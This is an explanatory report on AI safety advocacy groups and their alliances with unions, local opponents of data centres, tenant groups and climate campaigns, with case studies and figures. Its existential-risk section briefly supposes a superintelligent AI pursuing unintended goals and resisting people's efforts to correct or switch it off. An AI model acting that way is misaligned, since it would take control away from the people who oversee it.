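# AI safety advocacy and its alliances with labour, housing and environmental campaigns

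## The groups that oppose AI development and what each wants

AI safety advocacy is the attempt to persuade governments, companies and the public to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, charities and activists, does most of this work, and its members worry above all about systems that nobody has built yet. Since 2025, some of them have shared marches, open letters, proposed laws and organisations with people who object to present problems, such as a lost job, a higher electricity bill, a rent increase, or a data centre (a building full of computers that train or run AI models) being built nearby. An alliance between groups that oppose AI development for different reasons is called a broad coalition. Most attempts to build one are American and date from 2026.

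### Existential risk

The safety movement's central fear is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. If it pursued other goals and could out-plan the people trying to correct it, they might be unable to switch it off, and it could do enormous harm without hating anyone. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) retells the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine instructed only to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humanity in the process.

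People who fear that AI will cause human extinction may care little about water or rents. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Campaigners reprinted the remark in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is as bad, in expectation, as the certain loss of 800 million, even without counting everyone who would have been born later. The groups also need different remedies. Driving a data centre out of a county solves the residents' problem, but it doesn't reduce the risk of extinction if the company builds in the next county or another country. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* said that a superintelligence developed anywhere threatens people everywhere. Some safety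 advocates also think the complaint about water is factually wrong. Understanding AI agrees with them in *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, saying that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms.

The indifference is often mutual. Most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Many on the American left go further and call the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps to sell it. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes this view and rejects it. By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning publicly about the pace of development. Their warnings make the fear harder to dismiss as a fringe belief, though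 anyone who suspects a sales pitch would expect the heads of AI companies to say such things.

### What the safety organisations ask for

In this movement, a "pause" means a halt, usually international, to the development of more capable AI models. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI on a chat server in 2023, and it now has volunteer groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. New training runs would need the agency's approval, and nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed. The limit would apply to models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or are likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Leading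 companies passed that threshold long ago. Narrow tools, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal.

PauseAI's leaders are fairly sparing with blame. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes divide the people racing to develop AI into those who feel trapped and would stop if others did, and those who are recklessly gambling with everyone's lives. A treaty would constrain the reckless, which would allow the others to stop too.

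Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because they wanted civil disobedience and were impatient with PauseAI's rule against breaking the law. Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and the group once marched behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". The group demands a permanent worldwide ban on AI as capable as people. Under a leader its members elected in autumn 2025, it also began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. One of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, told Morgan that the root of the problem was "corporations running the world".

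Stop the AI Race began with a much smaller request. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, organised its first march in March 2026. The marchers asked each company's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development (work on the most capable models) if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined because the demand was clear and somebody could conceivably meet it; he would have skipped a march against AI in general. In September, Trazzi (2026) went further in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, calling on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

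Two older charities work mostly through statements and publicity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence, which it said leading experts expected in under ten years (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The ban would last until scientists agreed that such systems were safe and the public supported building them. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither a pause nor a ban has the support of the whole movement. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking the subject seriously but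 asked for "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

### Unions, residents, tenants and politicians

Unions see AI as already harming workers. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labour, told Understanding AI that many in the labour movement see it as the latest way for managers to automate jobs and monitor the workers who remain. Union leaders who appeared with Sanders in April 2026 blamed "AI oligarchs", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). It is less clear what unions want from government. Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, could name a single aim for AI policy. Unions' firmest gains are in contracts, such as the limits on studios' use of AI that Hollywood's writers and actors won by striking in 2023. Some unions are less hostile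 to AI, and *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) found that many have reasons to back the industry.

Local opposition means campaigns by residents against a particular data centre or for a ban on data centres in their area. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, are typical of the people in the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. They did not know what a data centre was until officials approved one 300 yards from their home. They feared for the local aquifer, so they sued and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials. Environmental groups such as Food & Water Watch and the youth climate organisation Sunrise Movement make similar complaints nationally.

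The usual demand, beyond cancelling one project, is a data-centre moratorium, a temporary legal ban on building or approving new data centres. People often confuse this with a pause, which would stop companies from training stronger models but let them keep building data centres to run the models they already sell. A moratorium would still let companies train stronger models in the data centres they already own. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office added to the confusion in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* by describing a ban on construction as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

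Tenant groups' aims overlap least with those of AI safety advocates. They are involved mainly in San Francisco, where they worry that well-paid AI staff bid up rents and give landlords a motive to evict. Rent limits would help tenants whether or not anyone paused AI, and a pause might do little for them for years. The 18 partners that Irreplaceable lists for its walkout include a nurses' union and one or two climate groups, but no tenants' union.

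Populist politicians try to speak for several of these groups at once. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders listed the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and human survival as things AI would affect. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri puts job losses first and has sponsored a bill to track them. The terms these campaigns share can have different meanings. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the Sanders and Casar bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's much stricter definition requires a system to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

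| Group | Harm it fears | When | Whom it blames | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Extinction, loss of control | Within years | A race with both trapped and reckless runners | A pause by treaty |
| Stop AI | Extinction, plus job loss and surveillance | Now and within years | Corporations, billionaires | A permanent ban |
| Stop the AI Race | Extinction, loss of control | Within years | Company chiefs who will not commit | A pause if all rivals pause |
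| Future of Life Institute | Loss of control, economic upheaval, extinction | Within ten years | Racing companies | A ban until science and the public agree |
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction | No set date | Nobody in particular | Global priority for the risk |
| Unions | Job loss, surveillance at work | Now | Employers, "AI oligarchs" | Contract limits, a say in how AI arrives |
| Residents and environmental groups | Water use, bills, lost land | Now, or when building starts | Developers, local officials | Cancellation or a moratorium |
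| Tenant groups | Higher rents, eviction | Now | Landlords, the AI boom | Limits on rents and evictions |
| Populist politicians | Job loss, rule by the rich, for some extinction | Now and soon | Technology billionaires | Moratorium, ban, job-loss reporting |

### The inside game and the turn away from it

For most of its history, the AI safety movement sought influence through experts, officials and company staff rather than through mass campaigning. Over about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and people who came through the programmes they funded found work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The results included the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing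 requirements in the European Union's AI Act, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

Much of it was easy to undo. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on industry-friendly candidates. A year later Common Dreams (2026) put the network's projected spending on the midterm elections at $200 million. Industry allies in Congress also pushed for federal pre-emption, a national law or order that stops US states from making their own AI rules. The Senate rejected the first attempt 99 to 1, according to Demand Progress's *AI Preemption* (2026), but a new bill was before Congress by June 2026. Companies also weakened their own promises. Trazzi's March protest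 came after Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that good briefings fail because no voters back them. They base this on a meeting in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position and asked for more public support. They were appealing for funds when they wrote this, and one politician's polite reply is weak evidence. Still, their claim is consistent with how easily governments dropped rules that few voters knew about.

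Some of the new campaigning is online. ControlAI, a British safety charity, drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own YouTube channel, while a single video that it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. Attracting people to street protests has been harder. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". American safety protests used to draw about 25 people. The March 2026 march in San Francisco drew 200, and PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at one in London that February, but Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, found only about two dozen at a rally in September. By contrast, hundreds packed a planning meeting about one data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has some 8,000 residents. Low turnout gives the safety movement a reason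 to look for allies, though some of its members fear that the allies would take it over.

### Three ways to join causes

Groups this different can come together through a shared demand, a shared enemy, or an argument that one harm leads to another.

Groups that share a demand want the same measure, each for its own reasons. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) holds up the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s as the model. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and within about two years a million people rallied for it in New York. Trade unions and balanced-budget conservatives both supported the freeze without having to agree about pacifism. The nearest AI equivalent so far is a defensive one, a letter against federal pre-emption that more than 130 groups signed in June 2026, including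 the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). PauseAI's proposal to ban training on copyrighted material would similarly serve different interests, protecting artists and slowing the approach to superintelligence. Such alliances last only as long as the measure still serves each party.

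Groups need to agree on less when they share an opponent. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, helped bring labour, climate and child-safety organisations together against "tech monopolies" while leaving the detailed policies to each of them. Workers on a picket line and residents at a county hearing can easily share anger at a few very rich men. That anger fits concern about existential risk less well, because a superintelligence that escaped from a government laboratory or a workers' co-operative would be just as dangerous as one from a billionaire's company.

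The remaining method is to argue that one harm leads to another, so that people who care about the first have a reason to care about the second. One such argument links job loss to loss of human control. Workers have power partly because employers need their labour and governments need the taxes on their wages. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and states would come to depend on AI companies for revenue. By the time people wanted to stop those companies, they might be unable to, and humanity could lose control without any machine rebelling. Da Rui and Fournes similarly argue that the more deeply governments build AI into defence and public services, the harder it becomes to act against the suppliers.

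This kind of argument could give a union a stronger reason to support AI safety than a slogan would, but only if it is right, and it has gaps. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government could tax AI companies before it came to depend on them. The argument also applies only to some grievances, because no similar series of steps connects dry wells or high rents to the end of human control.

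Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. The group relies mainly on the first two methods. In its appeal for a walkout that October, it demanded a freeze on AI. It named careers, backyards, privacy and human survival in one sentence, and linked them by accusing the same executives of threatening all four.

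## Local opposition to data centres over electricity, water and land

Residents have stopped tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centres, far more than AI safety protesters have. Their complaints are mostly about utility bills, wells, noise and farmland rather than AI, and some are much better founded than others.

### Howell Township, Michigan

On 3 September 2025 the developer Randee LLC applied to rezone land in Howell Township for a "data processing facility". The site was 1,077 acres, mostly farmland, about 54 miles from Detroit, according to Planet Detroit (2025). In the application, which Howell Township (2025) included in its board papers, Randee promised more than $1 billion of investment, over 1,000 construction workers a day at the peak, and probably the largest tax bill in the county. It offered wide setbacks, shielded lighting and recycled cooling water, and said it would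 pay for the necessary roads, sewers and electrical works. It didn't name the company that would run the facility, but residents guessed it was Meta.

The planning commission heard the application on 23 September. So many people came that the commissioners moved the meeting to the high school, and it ended at 2:46 a.m. The minutes published by Howell Township (2025) name more than 80 speakers. Almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, according to Understanding AI. The minutes list water first among the topics but give no count. Forrester (2025), a local radio reporter, wrote in *'The Fight's Not Over'* that the biggest concern by far was the secrecy about who wanted to build. The two accounts could both be right, if water came up most often and secrecy made people angriest. Township officials had signed non-disclosure agreements about the project.

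"Artificial Intelligence" appears once in those minutes, between a suggestion about reusing existing buildings and a worry about contamination. Other residents may also have feared AI but talked about concerns such as wells because these were more likely to persuade the commissioners. The township's zoning ordinance required the commissioners to give reasons for their recommendation. They voted 6–0 to recommend refusal because the plan did not fit the township's land-use plan, clashed with neighbouring uses, would strain public services and suited the land no better than the existing zoning did.

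The final decision belonged to the township board. Only 34 people signed in at its October meeting, where the trustees asked their lawyers to look into a moratorium and set up a committee that included residents. On 20 November, 524 people signed in, and the trustees voted 7–0 for a six-month moratorium that did not cover Randee's pending application. One trustee moved to include it, but nobody supported him, so the board set a separate hearing for 8 December. Opponents were also unhappy that the board could waive the moratorium, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025), and they prepared a petition to force a referendum.

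Randee withdrew the day before the hearing. *Developers Withdraw Re-Zoning Application for Proposed Data Center in Howell Twp* (Rajkovic, 2025) includes an email in which the township's treasurer explained that the applicant was stepping back while the township worked on its rules. The moratorium could not have forced the withdrawal, because it did not cover this application. But the developer had little to gain from a vote, with a unanimous recommendation against it and several hundred angry people waiting.

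The residents' victory was provisional. A spokesman for Stantec, Randee's partner, would not say whether the developers planned to return. The moratorium was due to expire around 20 May 2026, and early that year the planning commission was discussing a permanent data-centre ordinance and a report from a citizens' research committee. Not everyone local was pleased with the outcome, since Operating Engineers 324 (2025), a construction union with an office in Howell, had written in support of the rezoning.

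### Cancelled projects and local bans

By June 2026, more than 800 groups in 49 states were opposing some 1,500 planned data centres, according to Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*. The news site Heatmap found that developers cancelled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition. Understanding AI estimates that these projects represented over $50 billion of spending. About 40% of projects that residents objected to did not go ahead.

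Other counts are much larger because they include delays. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI firm 10a Labs, found that opposition stalled or defeated projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025 (Engelfried 2026, *The data center backlash that's uniting America*). Teirstein and Yoder give a figure of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, for the first three months of 2026 alone. If both totals use the same method, the pace more than tripled. But stalled projects may well go ahead later, and developers may move cancelled ones elsewhere. After withdrawing from Matthews, North Carolina, one developer proposed a similar project a hundred miles to the north.

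Local bans have spread quickly too. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026) lists 34 entries for Michigan as of April, a few of them only proposals. In many of these places nobody had applied to build a data centre. Officials in Northville, Saginaw and Pittsfield Township wanted rules ready before a developer arrived, and Sterling Heights was using a zoning code written in 1978. Most of the bans last between six months and a year. American towns risk a lawsuit if they permanently exclude a lawful use of land, so a short moratorium gives them time to write restrictions that a court would accept. The water authority in Ypsilanti instead declined for a year to supply data centres.

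Data centres face local opposition in places that have little else in common. Seattle became the largest American city with a moratorium on them. Voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project that they fear will take water from the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

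### New York's order and Maine's veto

New York is the first state with a statewide moratorium, which comes from a governor's order, not a statute. The legislature did pass a bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would stop state permits for a year for new data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more at their peak. It would also require environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates for data centres, and labour protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

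On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 instead of signing the bill, though some outlets wrongly reported that day that she had signed it. Her staff told Axios that the order was the fastest route while talks on the bill continued (Axios, *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still on its way to her desk on 2 December, and that its supporters were rallying for her signature because they thought the order was too weak.

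The order is narrower. It applies to data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, and it requires the state's environmental department to shelve certain permits, such as those for wetlands, air and water. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that it does not affect local permits, so a large project that needs none of the listed state approvals could go ahead. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of data centres' effects. The law firm found no deadline for that study in the order, although Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, and other reporters described a limit of one year. By 12 February 2027, the agency must also publish proposals on connecting large users to the grid.

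The measure exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. These exemptions fit its aim of protecting rivers and electricity bills. A law meant to slow dangerous AI would probably not exempt research.

New York also gave up less than the headlines suggested, because it had almost no large data centres. However, Linklaters (2026) counted pending requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid as of May, with more than 8 gigawatts of that filed during 2025. Developers often file requests for sites they never build on, so the industry's actual loss is smaller than that and hard to estimate.

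Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project that she said had "strong local support from its host community and region" (Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*). The veto stood, and Quartz (2026) found in July that New York was the only state with such a ban in force. Mills's reasoning is hard to fault if the harm is local, since a town that wants a data centre should be able to have one. It would not persuade people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, because a town cannot consent to that risk on everyone else's behalf.

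### Electricity bills

The complaint about bills is well founded in some regions. When a regulated utility builds a power line or substation, it recovers the cost from its customers, plus a state-approved profit. If a line costs $100 million and the data centre it serves pays $70 million over the life of its contract, other customers pay the remaining $30 million. If the developer abandons the project after the utility has built the line, those customers may have to pay nearly the full cost.

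Randee's offer to cover electrical works in Howell would have dealt with some of that cost, but not with the price of generating power. In much of the eastern United States, utilities buy commitments from power stations to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction. A large new user raises the price of every commitment, including those that utilities buy on behalf of households. The auction price at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after. PJM's independent market monitor attributed some $23 billion to data centres, close to half the total cost of the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025. Many of those data centres did not exist yet, but the forecast of their demand was enough to raise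 the price.

A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a utility's spending is on wires and poles that cost the same however much power flows through them, so selling more power can lower the cost per unit. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases than other states. Their data end before June 2025, when customers began paying for the first of the expensive PJM auctions. The two findings are compatible, since growth lowers bills while a grid has spare power but raises them once power runs short.

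Campaigners sometimes overstate the damage. Quartz reported that electricity bills near major clusters of data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years. That figure matches one in a 2025 Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household's bill.

States can fix much of this without bans. In July 2026 New Jersey's governor signed laws that set separate rates for data centres and tighten control over new transmission lines, which campaigners welcomed in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). New York's unsigned bill would also create separate rates. Fair rates help households, but they make it harder to build a lasting movement against AI on households' anger, because the grievance goes away even though the data centre remains.

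### Water and land

Data centres use a small share of America's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, or about 48 million gallons a day. Farmers withdrew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, the year of the US Geological Survey's last full count, and factories with their own supply withdrew about 15 billion. Data centres therefore used about 0.04% as much water as irrigation and 0.3% as much as these factories. The comparison is rough, because some of the water that farms and factories withdraw flows back into rivers. Power stations supplying data centres used another 211 billion gallons in 2023, about twelve times the amount used on site, but the combined total is still far below agriculture's.

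National averages don't show how a data centre affects a local water supply, though. In Almira Township, Michigan, every household depends on groundwater. The township's *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026) justifies its moratorium partly by claiming that one very large data centre can use up to five million gallons a day, as much as 50,000 residents. That is an upper limit, and most sites use far less. In Howell Township, the figure circulating was one to two million gallons a day, which resident Cory Alchin cited in WHMI's *Howell Twp to Hold Public Hearing on Proposed Data Center*. At Almira's rate of 100 gallons per person a day, that would supply 10,000 to 20,000 people, more than Howell Township's population of about 8,000.

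One to two million gallons a day, spread over the 1,077 acres that Randee wanted, comes to between one and two feet of water a year. American farmers apply about a foot and a half to the land they irrigate, so the data centre would have needed roughly as much water as irrigated crops on the same land. That might make no difference to the aquifer in a valley full of irrigated alfalfa, but it would be a large new demand in a district where rain waters the fields and families rely on wells. The case against data centres over water is strongest in dry places, and Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two-thirds of those built or planned since 2022 were in areas already short of water.

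A data centre's demand for water and electricity also depends on how it is cooled. Evaporative cooling removes heat cheaply but consumes water. A closed loop recirculates the same water and needs little more once it is full, but its chillers usually use more electricity. Residents in Howell raised both methods at the November meeting. A township can require a closed loop, but this shifts some of the burden from the wells to the grid.

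Complaints about land are harder to test, since they concern what people want their township to be. Randee promised "hundreds" of employees, vendors and contractors, while Alchin expected about 50 long-term jobs, which would mean more than 20 acres per job. The developers also promised to keep noise at the boundary to 55 decibels (Forrester), which is a little quieter than conversation but would be continuous.

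### Gas turbines in Memphis

Air pollution has been the strongest complaint in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a very large data centre called Colossus there in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed, and used gas turbines on the site to supply the rest. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and were already near heavy industry.

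In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of xAI's site, counted 35 turbines there in aerial photographs. xAI had no air permits for them. Local officials had accepted that temporary turbines did not need permits, but the law centre disputed this. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company later installed more just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second site.

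Evidence of the harm is mixed. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since the data centre opened. Neither result shows how much illness the turbines have caused. It is fair to say that xAI added a substantial source of pollution to an area that already had too much, and did so before regulators had examined it.

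Pollution from xAI's turbines is the local grievance closest to the safety movement's own complaints. xAI did not want to wait for a grid connection because its rivals were not waiting either, and PauseAI blames the same hurry for poor safety testing. The link has limits, since either problem can occur without the other and an unhurried company could still build a dangerous model.

### Why climate groups joined

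Residents began organising against data centres before environmental organisations did. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which protects forests in the South, told Engelfried that the size and speed of the proposals had caught many groups "flat-footed", and that communities had to do the early organising themselves.

Climate groups had reason to care about data centres because a utility that expects a surge in demand has a case for building new gas plants and keeping old coal plants open. They also needed a new campaign. The Green New Deal Network, a national alliance of climate, labour and social justice organisations, closed on 31 December 2025 after the Trump administration dismantled much of what it had campaigned for. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes how Saul Levin, the network's campaigns director, turned to data centres. A group chat he set up for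 local opponents grew to about 350 members.

In New York, the environmental groups put affordability first. "1 in 4 New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills," Liz Moran began in Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. A letter to Hochul published by Food & Water Watch (2026) called data centres "one of the worst affordability and environmental threats" facing the state. NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 groups behind the state's climate law, also warned about "a few tech oligarchs". These organisations gained a cause that voters already cared about and a hearing from people in rural districts who had stopped listening to them on climate. They also won the moratorium, though it is a smaller gain for the climate than it sounds, because it postpones new demand in a state with few data centres and closes no existing power plant.

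These campaigns may lose conservative support in places like Box Elder County as climate organisations become more visible in them. "This feels to me like the early days of the fracking fight," Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder. Many Republicans at first opposed fracking, a method of extracting gas by forcing water into rock, and when New York banned it in 2014, Beauchamp expected other states to follow. Fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials then recast the cause as a green attack on working people, and only five states have a ban today.

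### How often the dangers of AI come up

Nobody has counted how often residents mention the dangers of AI itself, but the records suggest that they rarely do. In Howell, AI comes up as a topic once in the minutes from three busy months, although a few speakers in October and November also worried about "weaponization" of data. None of the reasons *Michigan Moratoria* gives for the state's bans concerns what AI might become. The Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians put "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Centers" in the title of its resolution, but it acted out of concern for resources, land and openness. The environmental groups in New York talked about bills, pollution and noise. Understanding AI notes that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centres meet almost no resistance. If their neighbours were mainly afraid of AI, they would probably oppose these factories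 too.

Some local opponents are also concerned about AI itself. Teirstein and Yoder include "existential fears about AI" among the reasons people turn up to local fights, alongside light pollution and greenhouse gases. In Seattle, 350 Seattle and the local Democratic Socialists of America held public discussions about the AI industry in autumn 2025, months before anyone announced a large data centre in the city, so their interest may continue after any local threat has passed. Resentment of the technology companies' owners is more common than fear of AI. "These guys are real, actual villains to a lot of people," Beauchamp said of the companies' chief executives.

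AI safety organisations had no visible part in either Howell or New York. The Howell minutes list speakers' names and addresses but not their affiliations, so a PauseAI volunteer could have been among them. The people who ran that campaign, however, were neighbours of the site. Safety groups had few members in places like Howell, and some of their supporters would have felt uneasy about repeating the national claims about water. They could have argued honestly about electricity bills or turbines, but a township board probably wouldn't have wanted to hear about superintelligence, especially at two in the morning. Organisers made a more deliberate attempt to connect the causes at the national data-centre protest of 18 July 2026, four days after Hochul signed her order.

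## Trade unions divided between jobs lost and jobs gained

Most unions in the building trades, which represent workers such as electricians and pipefitters, want data centres built, and the union that backed the rezoning in Howell Township was typical of them. Unions of nurses, flight attendants and drivers are among the sharpest critics of AI. Most of these unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions that represent nearly 15 million workers. Safety advocates who hope for labour's support are therefore dealing with a federation that cannot easily take a side.

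### What unions fear

Drivers have the clearest complaint. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent many of them, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, said the technology's whole purpose was to get rid of the driver. Its makers hardly dispute this, but argue that too many people die in crashes to keep human drivers once machines are safer.

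Nurses worry more about how AI changes the jobs that remain. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, said in April 2026 that hospital executives were using untested systems to justify unsafe staffing levels, replace nurses' clinical judgment and turn remote patient monitoring into a way of watching staff. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that union leaders were most concerned about surveillance and mass layoffs.

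AI can also weaken a union without anyone losing a job. An employer can hold out longer against a strike if software can do even a third of the work, and can replace strikers more easily if software lets a novice do what used to take ten years' experience. Members would then get worse terms in their next contract.

### Evidence on AI and job losses

Employers blame AI for a growing share of the job cuts they announce, but those cuts are still a tiny part of all job losses. American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the most for that month since 2022, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They attributed 28% of them to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of all announced cuts and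 160% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That is about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Announced cuts of all kinds were down 41% from 2025, and unemployment in October was 4.1%.

The count could be too high or too low. A company that blames AI sounds more forward-looking than one that admits to weak sales, so some of the 142,393 probably lost their jobs for other reasons. But the count leaves out employers who stop hiring, and most of the early harm to workers from AI may come that way, since several studies find that people at the start of their careers are worse affected.

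Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings looked for a broader effect, reasoning that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most exposed occupations would fall. They found a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their data stop in mid-2025, though, and the models employers use now are much more capable.

The recent announcements also come from a wider range of companies. Consumer-goods makers and insurers featured heavily in November, and Procter & Gamble plans to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation. For now, the unions' case, like the safety movement's, depends mostly on forecasts. Many of those forecasts come from AI executives. Mills Rodrigo quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", and notes that Anthropic's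 Dario Amodei warned in 2025 of unemployment as high as 20%. Altman softened his predictions somewhat in May 2026. If unemployment stays near 4%, union members may stop listening to such warnings.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centres are already creating jobs for construction workers. Oracle and the developer Related Digital are building a campus for OpenAI's Stargate project in Saline Township, Michigan. In *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025), the Michigan Governor's Office promised 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 more around the county. About 700 union tradespeople were working there by the summer of 2026, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

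The imbalance is greater at ordinary sites. Data-centre companies told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research and audit commission, in 2024 that about 1,500 people work on a building at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them on contract. If the construction crew averages half its peak size over 15 months, construction takes about 940 worker-years, which the permanent staff would need almost 19 years to match.

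Industry supporters quote the construction figure and opponents quote the permanent one, which is why George Mason University (2026) called employment "the single most misused data-center statistic." It put average construction employment across Virginia, the industry's largest market, at roughly 59,000. The jobs on each site are temporary, but the trade as a whole can stay busy for years if developers keep starting new sites.

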